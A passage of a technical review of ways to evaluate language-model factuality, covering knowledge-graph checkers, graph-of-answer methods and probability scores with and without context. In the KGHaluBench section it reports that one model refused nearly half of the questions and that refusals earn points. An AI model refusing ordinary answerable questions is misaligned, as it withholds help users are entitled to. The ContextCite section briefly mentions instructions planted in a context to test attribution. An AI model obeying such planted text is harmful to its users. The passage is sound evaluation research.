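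The cosine probably can't make this distinction. Embedding models tend to give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, including many opposites, and "indication" and "contraindication" also share most of their letters. If their cosine were 0.8 and u were 1, the claim that a drug is indicated for a disease would score 0.8 because of an edge recording that it is contraindicated. The score could be negative only if the average cosine were negative, since everything in the denominator is positive. u probably doesn't help either, because the same drugs have both indications and contraindications, so the two relations should often occur together.

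The 0.8 is an assumption, and the paper's main text doesn't report a measured similarity for the pair. An evaluator could easily check it by taking known triples from the graph, replacing each relation with its opposite, and seeing whether the scores fall below zero. If they don't, a hand-written list of incompatible relations would solve the problem for the most dangerous pairs.

The insulin example shows a different weakness. Both edges on the path are true and the score is positive, but insulin doesn't treat blindness. The path shows only that insulin and blindness are related. Other paths do prove a claim. For example, if a company built a ship and that company is in Papenburg, then a company in Papenburg built the ship. Whether a path proves a claim depends on how its relations combine, which averaging their cosines doesn't capture.

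A true claim with no direct edge in the graph can also get a low positive score. A score such as 0.23 could belong to a false claim about related things or to a true claim that the graph supports only indirectly. FAITH's scores are therefore more useful for ranking claims or comparing models than for deciding whether one claim is true.

### How well did FAITH agree with clinicians?

For the main test, Zhou and colleagues recruited 20 clinicians in the UK, each with at least five years of practice, to rate answers to 16 medical questions. The answers came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the official answer key. Each clinician rated five answers for factuality, relevance and potential harm on five-point scales and also gave an overall rating. At least two clinicians rated each answer, and the kappa for agreement between them was 0.64.

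FAITH's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, where 1 means that the two rise together in a perfect straight line. Every other automatic score in the study had a considerably lower correlation with the ratings. BLEU-4, which counts short sequences of words that an answer shares with a reference, had a correlation of 0.081.

However, the sample was small, with at most 48 answers (three for each of 16 questions). Even if all 48 were included and independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.51 to 0.82. Part of the correlation may also reflect where the answers came from. The clinicians rated the official answers highest, GPT-4o's second and Llama 3.1's lowest, so a score that only distinguished the three sources would also correlate with the ratings.

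The researchers also tested whether FAITH could find the error in an answer. When a clinician gave an answer less than full marks for factuality, the researchers asked the clinician to pick its most incorrect claim, and compared this with the claim that FAITH scored lowest. Precision was 0.65 and recall 0.59, which gives an F₁ of 0.62. In 83.6% of cases, the clinician's choice was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims. This result is less impressive if the answers were short, because five claims picked at random from an answer with six would include the clinician's choice 83% of the time.

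To test how much FAITH depends on its graph, Zhou and colleagues deleted 20% of the edges in UMLS, deleted 20% of the nodes, or inserted 20% false edges. Performance fell when they removed nodes or added false edges. A deleted node makes every claim about that concept uncheckable, and a false edge can create a short path between unrelated concepts. They don't report a similar fall for deleted edges, perhaps because the search can usually find another route. If so, FAITH tolerates missing edges well, but its scores must depend more on whether two concepts are generally related than on whether the graph contains the particular fact. When the researchers replaced UMLS with two other medical graphs, the ranking of the language models stayed the same but performance changed.

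When GPT-4o paraphrased each answer ten times while keeping the medical terms, FAITH's scores varied by an average of only 1.4% of their mean, as one would expect, since FAITH reduces an answer to triples before scoring it. On a separate set of 345 summaries of clinical trials, its scores had a correlation of 0.61 with expert ratings.

### FactKG and the choice of edges

Researchers who want to compare graph-based checkers directly often use a dataset by Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *FactKG*. It contains about 108,000 claims with the label "supported" or "refuted", based on the 2015 edition of DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. The claims are of five kinds, which these examples about the cruise ship AIDAstella and its builder illustrate:

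| Kind | Example | What the graph must contain |
|---|---|---|
| One-hop | AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft. | One matching triple |
| Conjunction | AIDA Cruise line operated the AIDAstella which was built by Meyer Werft. | Two matching triples |
| Existence | Meyer Werft had a parent company. | Any "parent company" edge from Meyer Werft |
| Multi-hop | AIDAstella was built by a company in Papenburg. | An edge to some builder, and an edge from that builder to Papenburg |
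| Negation | AIDAstella was built by a company, not in Papenburg. | An edge to some builder, and an edge from that builder to a place other than Papenburg |

Kim and colleagues made most of the refuted claims by replacing an entity in a true claim with another of the same type. The new entity had to be more than four steps away from the claim's entities in the graph, and an entailment model had to classify the old and new sentences as contradictory. For some one-hop claims they changed the relation instead, for example from "current team" to "former team". Two graduate students reviewed 1,000 of the altered claims, and both judged 99.4% of them refuted, so the labels are reliable. However, a distant replacement is easier to detect than a plausible error such as the name of a rival shipyard. The researchers also rewrote many claims in a conversational style ("Have you heard about Obama? He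 was president!").

FactKG doesn't test whether a system can link a claim's entities to nodes in the graph, the step that caused most of the trouble in the Wikidata study. *Fact or Fiction?* (2024) explains that every claim comes with a list of its entities as they appear in the graph, although *ClaimPKG* (2025) describes entity linking as something FactKG requires. A system still has to choose the relevant edges from the hundreds an entity may have, and then judge whether they support the claim.

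The original baseline, adapted from an earlier system called GEAR, uses two trained classifiers to choose the edges. One predicts which relations matter and the other predicts how many steps to take. For the claim about Papenburg, they should predict the relations "ship builder" and "location" and a length of two steps. The system then follows these relations from AIDAstella. If a path reaches Papenburg, it becomes evidence for the claim. If none does, the system picks one of the paths at random, which may serve as evidence against the claim. A third model uses the chosen paths to decide whether the claim is supported.

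*FactGenius* (Gautam and Pop, 2024) replaces the two classifiers with a language model, Llama 3. The model receives the claim and a list of each entity's relations, and selects the relations that might help. Because it may misspell or invent a relation, the software keeps only relations in the graph whose names closely match the model's choices. A second version compares each entity's relations with the choices for all the entities together, in case the model picked the right relation but assigned it to the wrong entity. A smaller model, RoBERTa, trained on FactKG, then gives the verdict.

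Its accuracy was 87% on a reduced graph that contained only the relations relevant to FactKG, and 84% on the full DBpedia. The full graph is the more realistic test, because the relations needed to check a claim aren't normally known in advance. Accuracy also depended heavily on the final classifier, and was only 68% when Llama 3 gave the verdict itself without training on the dataset.

FactGenius uses only edges attached directly to the entities in the claim, but it can still handle many two-step claims. For example, it can connect AIDAstella to Papenburg when the claim doesn't name Meyer Werft, because each has an edge to Meyer Werft. This doesn't work if two unnamed nodes lie between the entities, because the edge between those nodes isn't attached to either entity.

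*DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, searches further out in the graph. It retrieves every triple attached to the claim's entities and uses a language model to select the most relevant. The model then writes one argument that the evidence supports the claim and another that the evidence refutes it, and gives each position a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the scores differ by at least 0.5, the system returns a verdict. Otherwise it adds the newly found entities and searches again, for up to five rounds.

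One claim was that Aaron Boogaard came from Canada, where one of the languages is French. The first round of the search found only his place of birth. The scores were 0.55 for the claim and 0.45 against, so the search continued. The second round also started from Canada and found that French is spoken there. The scores changed to 0.95 for and 0.10 against, and the system accepted the claim.

DARE reached 88.12% accuracy using Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model with no training on FactKG. Accuracy fell by 15.9 points when the researchers passed along all the triples instead of selecting the relevant ones, so finding the right facts is not enough if they are mixed with many irrelevant ones. Limiting the system to a single round lowered accuracy by 18.0 points. The 88.12% figure may be slightly too high, because it is the best result the researchers report from comparing different limits on the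 number of rounds, and they don't mention using separate data to choose the limit.

Li and colleagues compare DARE with PGR, which has GPT-4o write a small program of graph queries for each claim. The table adds FactGenius, which their comparison leaves out:

| System | How it chooses edges | All claims | Multi-hop claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the claims alone | No graph | 65% | 70% |
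| GEAR | Classifiers predict relations and steps | 78% | 69% |
| FactGenius, full DBpedia | Language model selects from attached relations | 84% | 82% |
| PGR with GPT-4o | Language model writes graph queries | 87% | 76% |
| DARE | Language model filters attached triples, in rounds | 88% | 77% |

DARE has the highest overall accuracy, but FactGenius does better on multi-hop claims even though it searches only one step from each entity. Training probably explains part of this advantage. Without access to the graph, BERT got 70% of the multi-hop claims right and RoBERTa got 74%. They may have retained some of the facts from their original training on Wikipedia, or learned patterns in how the researchers worded true and false claims. FactGenius uses the same trained RoBERTa for its verdicts, so part of its 82% accuracy may not come from the edges it retrieved.

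## What can a knowledge graph not decide?

Every claim in FactKG has a label because the researchers started from facts in the graph. A language model can make claims about anything, and the graph often contains nothing to confirm or contradict them.

### Missing triples

If Wikidata lists no awards for a novelist, she may have won none, or nobody may have entered the ones she won. This is the *open-world problem*. A company's payroll database doesn't have this problem, because anyone missing from the database isn't on the payroll. A knowledge graph of the whole world can't be that complete, so the evaluator needs a policy for missing triples.

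Suppose a model writes a short biography of the novelist with ten claims. The graph confirms six and conflicts with one. It has no matching triple for the other three, which concern a third child and two writers who influenced her. The graph lists two children and no influences. The score depends on the policy:

| Policy for missing triples | What happens to the three claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
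| Count them as false | All three count against the model | 6/10 = 60% |
| Leave them out | None of them counts | 6/7 ≈ 86% |
| Assume that some relations are complete | The third child counts as false, and the influences don't count | 6/8 = 75% |

A common version of the last policy assumes that if the graph has any values for a relation, it has all of them. This is reasonable for a person's parents but not for an author's books, because volunteers may have entered only the famous ones.

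According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026), fact-checking methods that rely on the graph alone tend to assume local completeness, so they treat a missing link as evidence against a claim. Other methods treat the graph as incomplete and search for the missing fact in web pages or other texts.

If the graph's seven verdicts are right, between 60% and 90% of the claims in the biography are true. An evaluator can report that range, which is more informative than any of the three scores. The policies also reward different behaviour. If the model added five claims that the graph doesn't cover, whether true or invented, its score would fall from 60% to 40% under the first policy and stay at 86% under the second.

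Some topics are missing more triples than others. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikidata had about 118 million entities in August 2025 but under-represents non-English entities and marginalised topics. Counting missing triples as false would therefore penalise accurate answers about a Bolivian village more than those about Paris. Coverage also varies by relation, as the Wikidata lookup of GPT-4.1's facts showed for claims about who influenced whom.

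### Wrong and outdated triples

A graph can also contain a relevant triple that is wrong. *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists errors that automatic extraction and merging introduce: facts attached to the wrong entity, outdated values, relations with the wrong scope, and edges that no evidence supports.

Shami and colleagues used samples from two real graphs, YAGO and DBpedia. People had checked each triple in the samples and found 99% correct in the YAGO sample and 85% in the DBpedia sample. The DBpedia sample comes from the October 2015 edition, so the 85% figure doesn't describe the current graph.

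Even a modest error rate in a knowledge graph can distort a check of a fairly accurate model. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 dates of birth right, and 15% of the dates in the graph are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 14 of the model's correct dates will conflict with the graph. The model's five wrong dates will conflict too, for a total of about 19. Nearly three quarters of these conflicts will come from errors in the graph. If only 1% of the graph's dates were wrong, the share would be about one in six.

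The graph's errors may not be independent of the model's, though. DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia, and language models train on Wikipedia too. If both have picked up the same mistake, the lookup confirms a false claim.

Outdated triples cause a similar problem. If a footballer changed clubs last month and the graph still lists the old one, a correct claim about the new club fails the check. The evaluator should record which edition of the graph was used and compare its date with the period the claim is about. A 2015 edition is fine for checking who wrote *Emma*, but not who runs a company now.

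### Claims that don't fit into a triple

Many claims include a detail that a triple cannot express, such as a date or a condition, and a checker that ignores that detail may confirm a false claim. For example, the triple (Barack Obama, position held, US president) appears to confirm the false claim that Obama was president in 2007.

Attaching a *qualifier* to the triple fixes this case. A qualifier is extra information, such as a start date or a place. If the triple for Obama's presidency has a start date of 2009, the claim about 2007 conflicts with the graph. In *Wikontic*, Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues (2025) use qualifiers when they turn text into a graph. Their system takes a sentence about Christopher Nolan directing *Inception* in 2010, extracts the triple (Nolan, directed, Inception) and attaches "point in time: 2010". They point out that such details usually can't stand as separate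 facts, since "2010" means little without the event it dates.

Qualifiers work less well for other kinds of claim, as these invented examples show:

| Kind of claim | Example | What a qualifier can do | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | "She was mayor until 2019." | Record when the office began and ended | Little, if the dates are correct |
| Quantity | "The town has about 40,000 residents." | Record the year of the count | Whether 37,500 is close enough to "about 40,000" |
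| Negation | "The drug isn't approved for children." | Limit an approval to adults | Whether a separate approval for children is missing from the graph |
| Causation | "The drought caused the famine." | Date both events | Whether the famine would have happened anyway |
| Opinion | "It is her best novel." | Name the critic who said so | Whether the critic is right |
| Degree | "The treatment slightly reduces pain." | Record a measured effect | Whether that effect counts as slight |

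For quantities, the evaluator can set a tolerance in advance, for example 5% for a population. Negative claims can be checked only if someone has entered the negation explicitly. Wikidata lets editors do this by recording that a property has no value, for instance that a person had no spouse. For claims about causation and degree, the graph would need to include the study or argument behind the claim, and it is then easier to check the text itself.

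A qualifier such as a date also helps only if the software uses it. The extraction step has to keep the claim's date, and the query has to compare it with the date in the graph. If either step drops the date, the software checks only the bare triple.

### Can language models check the graph?

One could ask language models to find the errors in a graph. Shami and colleagues tested this with FactCheck, a benchmark of 13,530 facts. It includes the YAGO and DBpedia samples and also FactBench, in which researchers made the false facts by altering true ones. FactBench's 54% share of correct facts is therefore a design choice and doesn't measure any graph's quality.

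The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) and GPT-4o mini. In the simplest test, the model used only what it had learned in training to judge whether a fact was correct. In another, software turned the fact into a sentence and several questions, searched Google, and gave the model passages from the pages it found. The software excluded the graph's own sources, such as Wikipedia, because a page can't independently confirm a fact that came from it.

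The table gives the range of F₁ scores for the five models at identifying false facts:

| Source | Facts | Relations | Correct | F₁ with a simple prompt | F₁ with web evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 2,800 | 10 | 54% | 0.71–0.74 | 0.80–0.90 |
| YAGO | 1,386 | 16 | 99% | 0.01–0.02 | 0.02–0.03 |
| DBpedia | 9,344 | 1,092 | 85% | 0.29–0.36 | 0.33–0.39 |

The YAGO scores are low mainly because false facts are rare. The sample contains only about 14 of them. Even a model that found all 14 but wrongly rejected 10% of the correct facts would have an F₁ of about 0.17.

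Shami and colleagues attribute the result to a bias towards calling facts true, but their other scores suggest the opposite bias for some models. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o mini had an F₁ of 0.48 for YAGO's correct facts. Since 99% of the facts are correct, this means it accepted only about a third of the correct ones. It wrongly rejected more than 900 facts, which would make the few real errors hard to find.

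When models relied on parametric knowledge, their verdicts changed with the prompt. A structured prompt with worked examples raised Mistral's F₁ for DBpedia's correct facts from 0.79 to 0.89 but lowered its F₁ for false facts from 0.34 to 0.20, as the model became more likely to accept facts in general. The same change lowered GPT-4o mini's F₁ for correct facts from 0.56 to 0.36.

Web evidence helped greatly on FactBench, but the results on DBpedia were mixed. Gemma 2's F₁ for correct facts fell from 0.85 to 0.79, while Qwen2.5's rose from 0.63 to 0.82. The researchers suggest that DBpedia's many relations make it harder to find relevant pages. The age of the facts may also contribute, because a newer page can contradict a fact that was correct in 2015. Each verdict also took longer with web passages, about 2 seconds compared with 0.2 to 0.4 seconds for the simple prompt, not counting the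 time to collect the pages.

The researchers also had the four open models vote, with another model deciding ties. Voting evened out the results but didn't reliably beat the best single model. On FactBench with the simple prompt, voting gave an F₁ of 0.68 or 0.69 for correct facts, depending on the tie-breaker, compared with 0.75 for Gemma 2 alone. The models mostly got the same facts right and wrong, so extra votes added little independent information.

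These are small or old models, and newer systems do better. Ma and colleagues built SHARP, in which the language model Qwen3-Max plans an investigation and then gathers evidence in steps. It can look up definitions, neighbouring facts and paths in the graph, and search Wikipedia and the web. Its accuracy was 87.1% on triples from Freebase, an older knowledge graph, and 93.6% on triples from Wikidata. Accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points without the web and Wikipedia searches, and by 9 to 10 without the graph tools.

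Half the triples in those tests were false, a much higher share than in a good graph. On the Wikidata set, SHARP accepted 89.1% of the correct triples and, judging from its overall accuracy, rejected about 98% of the false ones. At these rates, in a graph of 1,000 triples, it would flag about 10 wrong triples and 108 correct ones if 1% were wrong, and about 147 wrong triples and 93 correct ones if 15% were wrong.

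Ma and colleagues recommend human review instead of automatic changes to the graph when the evidence conflicts or is insufficient. They also examined the evidence behind 100 of SHARP's correct verdicts and judged it insufficient in 15.

### Questions made from a graph

The open-world problem arises when a model chooses what to claim. Robertson and colleagues avoid most of it by choosing the questions from the graph. Their benchmark, KGHaluBench, works like this:

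1. The software picks a random entity in Wikidata and three of its facts. It skips entities with fewer than three suitable facts.
2. It asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that covers those three points. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children.
3. A filter detects refusals and compares the rest of the answers with the entity's Wikipedia description. If the two are too dissimilar, the answer gets no points.
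4. For the remaining answers, an entailment model and a language model check whether the answer contains each of the three facts.

Each correct fact earns one point. The benchmark then adjusts the score for question difficulty, since models get more facts right about famous people than about obscure paintings. GPT-5 had the highest adjusted score of the 25 models, 65.6%. Newer models have since replaced those in the test, so the ranking matters less than how the benchmark works.

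An omitted fact counts as incorrect, which is reasonable because the question asked for it, but a low score can therefore reflect omissions as well as false statements. A refusal gets one of the three points, so a model that refused every question would score 33% before the adjustment, while Gemma 2 9B scored 19.5% after it. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 49% of the questions and GPT-5 refused 10%, so their scores partly reflect how willing they were to answer.

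The fact check also covers only the three chosen facts. An answer that gets all three right and resembles the Wikipedia description overall can receive full marks even if it invents several other facts. The automatic checks agreed with human judgements 79% of the time when comparing answers with the description and 88% of the time when checking individual facts.

KGHaluBench is a good way to test what a model knows about entities that Wikidata covers well. It doesn't test whether a model's claims follow from a document, because the model receives no document.

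### Truth and support come apart

The same mismatch affects any lookup in a graph of world facts. If a summary correctly repeats the employee count from a company's annual report, the lookup rejects the count when Wikidata has a different figure. The lookup also accepts a true detail about the company's founder even if the report never mentions the founder.

An evaluator checking claims against a knowledge graph would reject a faithful summary of a mistaken report, even if the graph were perfect. To test support, the evaluator has to compare the claim with the context, and some researchers do this by building graphs from the context or the answer.

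### GraphEval: a graph of the answer

*GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), an early example of this approach, turns the answer into a graph and checks each triple against the original context. For example, the answer might be "The council approved the bridge. It will cost £4 million."

1. A language model lists the entities: the council, the bridge and £4 million.
2. It works out which expressions refer to the same entity, so "it" becomes "the bridge".
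3. It identifies the relations, which gives (council, approved, bridge) and (bridge, will cost, £4 million).
4. An entailment model compares each triple with the context and returns the probability that they are inconsistent. Suppose the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.83.
5. If any triple has a probability above 0.5, GraphEval flags the whole answer. Here it also returns the triple about the cost, which shows the user where to look.

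The first three steps use a single call to the language model, with only the answer as input. This keeps computation down when the context is long.

Sansford and colleagues used Claude 2 to build the graphs and tested three entailment models with and without this step. The scores are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones:

| Entailment model | SummEval | QAGS-C | QAGS-X |
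|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 66.0 → 71.5 | 63.5 → 72.2 | 75.5 → 75.2 |
| TRUE | 61.3 → 72.4 | 61.8 → 71.7 | 72.6 → 73.9 |
| TrueTeacher | 74.9 → 79.2 | 75.6 → 78.1 | 79.0 → 79.6 |

The average gain was 6.2 points, but this mostly reflects SummEval, which supplies 1,600 of the 2,074 summaries. The gain was negligible on QAGS-X, where summaries average 18 words. Such a short text has few facts to separate, and extracting them may lose some of its meaning.

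The improvement from GraphEval may have little to do with graphs. GraphEval checks the triples one at a time and never uses the connections between them, so it works much like splitting an answer into atomic claims. The experiment compared GraphEval with judging the whole summary at once, so it doesn't show whether triples work better than claims written as sentences.

Sansford and colleagues also had a language model correct the flagged triples and rewrite the answer. Depending on the benchmark and the entailment model, 54% to 70% of the flagged answers then passed. But the same detector checked the corrections, so an answer could pass with an error the detector missed. The researchers acknowledge that people should check the corrections.

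### Comparing an answer graph with a context graph

Later systems also turn the context into a graph. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes one version in which a language model checks each fact in the answer by looking up that fact's entities in a graph of the retrieved context. *KEA Explain* (2025) extracts its graph in the same three stages as GraphEval, but for general-knowledge questions it takes the reference facts from Wikidata, so the comparison again tests whether a claim is true rather than whether the context supports it.

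Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, designed their method for legal documents. It builds graphs of the context, the question and the answer, and then calculates two scores. *Entity grounding* (EG) is the share of entities in the answer that also appear in the context or the question. *Relation preservation* (RP) is the share of relations in the answer that have a match there, with the same entities at both ends and a compatible label. The combined score is

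CFI = α × EG + (1 − α) × RP

with α typically about 0.7. If the software finds no relations in the answer, it leaves RP out.

In a hypothetical lease, Harbour Books occupies a shop and pays rent to Northgate. One answer says that Harbour Books occupies the shop but that Northgate pays the rent. All three entities appear in the lease, so EG is 1. Only one of the two relations matches, so RP is 0.5 and the combined score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Another answer also gets the occupier right but says that Harbour Books pays rent to Eastfield, which isn't in the lease. EG is then 2/3, RP is still 0.5, and the score is about 0.62.

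So the formula penalises a wrong name much more than swapped roles, although telling a landlord to pay the tenant's rent is at least as serious a mistake. An evaluator could avoid this by flagging every unmatched relation instead of averaging.

Noël and colleagues prove that EG and RP both equal 1 if the answer's graph fits entirely inside the combined graph of the context and question, and they call such an answer provably grounded. The proof doesn't cover errors in extracting the graphs from the text. If a lease lets a tenant leave early only after 60 days' notice, and the extraction drops that condition, then "the tenant may leave early" fits the graph. Including the question can also make an unsupported answer count as grounded. If a user asks why the tenant broke the lease when the document mentions no breach, an answer that repeats the false premise would match the question's graph.

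The method had an AUC of 0.94 on questions about leases, slightly above the 0.92 of an entailment model, and 0.84 on questions about court opinions, where the entailment model had 0.69. The researchers generated the test questions and made many of the wrong answers by replacing names, which is the error that entity grounding detects.

Testing the scores separately supports the same conclusion. Entity grounding alone had an average AUC of 0.87, relation preservation alone had 0.65, and the two combined had 0.89. Most of the detection came from checking whether names appeared in the source, which doesn't require a graph of relations.

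On TruthfulQA, a set of much shorter texts, the AUC was 0.42, worse than chance. More than 70% of the examples produced empty or nearly empty graphs. The method also did worse on leases with convoluted clauses (0.85), where the extraction missed some entities.

*GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the original text in the comparison. It builds one graph of the claim and one of the document. A graph neural network, which combines information from connected nodes, turns each graph into a set of numbers. A language model receives these numbers with the full text of the claim and document, and judges in a single call whether the document supports the claim.

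With Llama 3.3 70B, Chen and colleagues' graph method averaged 71.1% balanced accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.3% for the same model without graphs. GraphEval scored 65.1% and MiniCheck 68.1% on the same benchmarks. Some of the gain may come from training rather than the graphs, because Chen and colleagues trained the graph network on examples of supported and unsupported claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.6% without a graph, so even in early 2025 a stronger model reading the text could do better.

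### What extraction loses

All these methods depend on turning text into triples without losing anything important. Chepurova and colleagues measured this with MINE-1, a benchmark of 100 articles in which a language model judges how much of each article's information the graph retains. Their own system, Wikontic, retained 84% to 86%, depending on the model. KGGen, another extraction system, retained 44% to 73%, and GraphRAG 48%.

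If the extraction leaves a claim out of the answer's graph, the claim isn't checked and an error can pass. If it leaves a fact out of the context's graph, a claim supported by that fact has nothing to match and looks unsupported.

Suppose an answer has 100 supported claims, extracting a graph from the answer or the context retains 86% of the information, and the losses are independent. The answer's graph then contains 86 of the claims. About 74 of these match the context's graph, while 12 look unsupported. The 14 claims missing from the answer's graph go unchecked. If each extraction retained 48%, only 23 claims would match, 25 would look unsupported and 52 would go unchecked. GraphEval avoids the false alarms caused by a poor context graph because it compares the answer's triples with the full text of the context.

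Extraction also loses details within a claim. If the date is dropped from "Nolan directed *Inception* in 2012", the remaining triple is correct and the wrong date goes undetected. GraphEval prompts the language model not to split related information into separate triples, because splitting it could change the meaning. Qualifiers address this problem more systematically, but a conditional clause in a contract may still be easier to keep as a sentence.

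Chen and colleagues found that the quality of the graph mattered more for long documents. In one example, four models extracted triples from a text about a cancelled exam. The smallest model, Llama 8B, left the day and the reason for the cancellation out of its graph, and the checker reached the wrong verdict even though it also had the full text. For short claims, a missing detail such as "Saturday" made little difference because the checker could still find it in the text.

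They also note that no automatic method reliably assesses an extracted graph, so people have to do most of this work. An evaluator can at least compare a sample of answers with their graphs and count the claims that are missing or altered. Comparing the contexts with their graphs in the same way would show how many apparent errors are likely to be false alarms.

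## What does an answer's probability with and without the context reveal?

Comparing an answer's probability with and without the context keeps the answer's wording intact, whereas turning the answer into a graph can lose part of a claim before anyone checks it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it can also score existing text. The evaluator gives the model a finished answer and records each token's probability, first with the context in the prompt and then without it. If the context makes the answer much more probable, the answer depends on the context, at least for the scoring model.

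This *scoring model* only computes the probability of an existing answer, whereas in some other tests a model answers the question again. The scoring model can be different from the model that wrote the answer.

### The likelihood gap and the leave-one-out drop

The *likelihood gap* is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens with the context minus the average without it. For an answer with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, a question q and a context c, it is

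gap = (1/n) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | q, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | q, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

The probability of each token takes the earlier tokens of the answer as given, and these are the same in both runs. Suppose the context is a set of council minutes and the answer is "The vote was 8 to 3". With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | With the minutes | Without them | Difference in log-probability |
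|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| vote | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| was | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |
| to | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.25 |

The differences add up to 6.00, so the gap is 1.00. With natural logarithms, this means the minutes make the tokens about 2.7 times as probable on (geometric) average. Most of the effect comes from the two numbers. "The" and "was" are equally probable with or without the minutes, so they lower the average.

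To find out which passage matters, the evaluator removes one passage at a time and scores the answer again. The *leave-one-out drop* is the largest fall this causes:

drop = maxₖ (1/n) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | q, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | q, c without passage k, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

Suppose the minutes consist of an attendance list, the record of the vote and a budget report. Removing the record of the vote might lower the answer's average log-probability by 0.95, while removing either of the other passages might lower it by 0.02. The record of the vote is then the most likely source of the answer, because removing it causes the largest drop. Computing the gap between the scores with and without the full context takes two passes through the scoring model, and leave-one-out adds one more pass for each passage.

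### CoCo and pointwise mutual information

The idea predates ChatGPT. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, blamed false details in summaries on habits of language that a model learns in training. A model that has often read about green leaves may write "green leaves" even when the article describes red maple leaves. Their score, CoCo, compares the probability of each key word given the full article X with its probability given a version X′ that hides the relevant part:

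CoCo = average over the key words of [p(word | X) − p(word | X′)]

Counting only key words, such as nouns and verbs, prevents words like "the" from dominating the score. Xie and colleagues hide part of the article rather than removing all of it because a summarisation model given an empty input may assign almost every word a probability near zero.

In one example, an article reports that Tiger Woods completed 11 holes of practice at Augusta National on Monday. The summary begins "The American completed 11 holes", and CoCo scores "American" at 0.03, "Augusta" at 0.41 and "Monday" at 0.63. The low score for "American" is correct because the article doesn't mention Woods's nationality, even though he is American.

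Across three sets of summaries with human ratings, the best version of CoCo had correlations of 0.59, 0.24 and 0.44 with the ratings, compared with 0.49, 0.20 and 0.38 for the best competing scores. CoCo worked best when the researchers hid a whole sentence or a span of five words. When they hid a single word, the model could often predict it from the words around it.

*The Exploration of Knowledge-Preserving Prompts for Document Summarisation* (2023) found that CoCo also favoured summaries that copied more of the article's exact words, even over others that often matched the facts better. The other scores in this section probably share this bias to some degree, since a model that has seen a phrase in the context tends to give it a higher probability than a paraphrase.

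Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, applied the comparison to chatbots that answer from a document. For a response r, a document d and the conversation so far h, their score is

PMI = log [P(r | d, h) / P(r | h)]

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Here it equals the sum of the token differences in the table above, so the likelihood gap is the PMI divided by the number of tokens.

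On a benchmark of 11,059 chatbot responses, PMI had an AUC of 0.907 for separating responses that the document fully supported from the rest. The best existing score, a count of shared words, had an AUC of 0.804. Leaving out the conversation lowered PMI's AUC to 0.861, because a reply such as "Yes, twice" can't be understood without the question. The task was easier than finding invented facts, though, because the other responses included generic replies such as "I'm not sure about that", which make no claim whose probability the document could change.

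### ContextCite and random removals

Leave-one-out is slow when the context has many parts. If the evaluator wants to know which of 98 sentences mattered, it takes 98 extra passes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, needed only 32 for a context of that length. Their method removes many sentences at once and works out the effect of each from the combined results:

1. The software makes 32 versions of the context. In each version, it keeps or deletes every sentence at random, with equal probability.
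2. The model scores the same answer under each version. The software converts the answer's probability p to log[p / (1 − p)], which can take any value and so suits a linear formula better than p does.
3. The software fits a linear formula that predicts this value from which sentences are present. It uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero.
4. The weight of each sentence is its attribution score.

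In an invented example, the fitted formula is −5 + 4A + 2B, where A is 1 if sentence A is present and 0 if not, and likewise for B. The predicted probability of the answer is 0.73 with both sentences, 0.27 without B, 0.05 without A and 0.01 without either. Sentence A scores 4, sentence B scores 2 and the other 96 sentences score 0.

A small number of versions is enough because most statements depend on only a handful of sentences. The number required grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. Attribution still takes 32 times as much compute as writing the answer, although the same passes can be used for every statement in the answer.

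Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite by deleting the sentences it ranked highest and measuring how far the answer's probability fell. Across three datasets and two models, the probability fell at least as much as when they deleted sentences chosen by competing methods, which included text similarity and the model's attention weights. They also planted malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of cases. These tests show that ContextCite can find the text that influenced an answer, but they don't show whether that text supports the answer.

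### ConSens and the David Baker example

Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *CONSENS*, turned the comparison into a score between −1 and 1. It uses perplexity, which for a single word is 1 divided by its probability, so a word with a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. If P_E is the answer's mean perplexity with an empty context and P_C its mean perplexity with the real one, then

ConSens = 2 / (1 + e⁻ʳ) − 1, where r = log(P_E / P_C)

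This simplifies to (P_E − P_C) / (P_E + P_C). A score near 1 means the context made the answer much more probable, and a score around or below 0 means it didn't help.

In the paper's example, the question is what David Baker is known for, and the answer is "David Baker is a biochemist and computational biologist". The context says he is an American scientist who pioneered methods to design proteins and predict their structures. The calculation leaves out words that also appear in the question and words such as "a" and "and", so three words remain:

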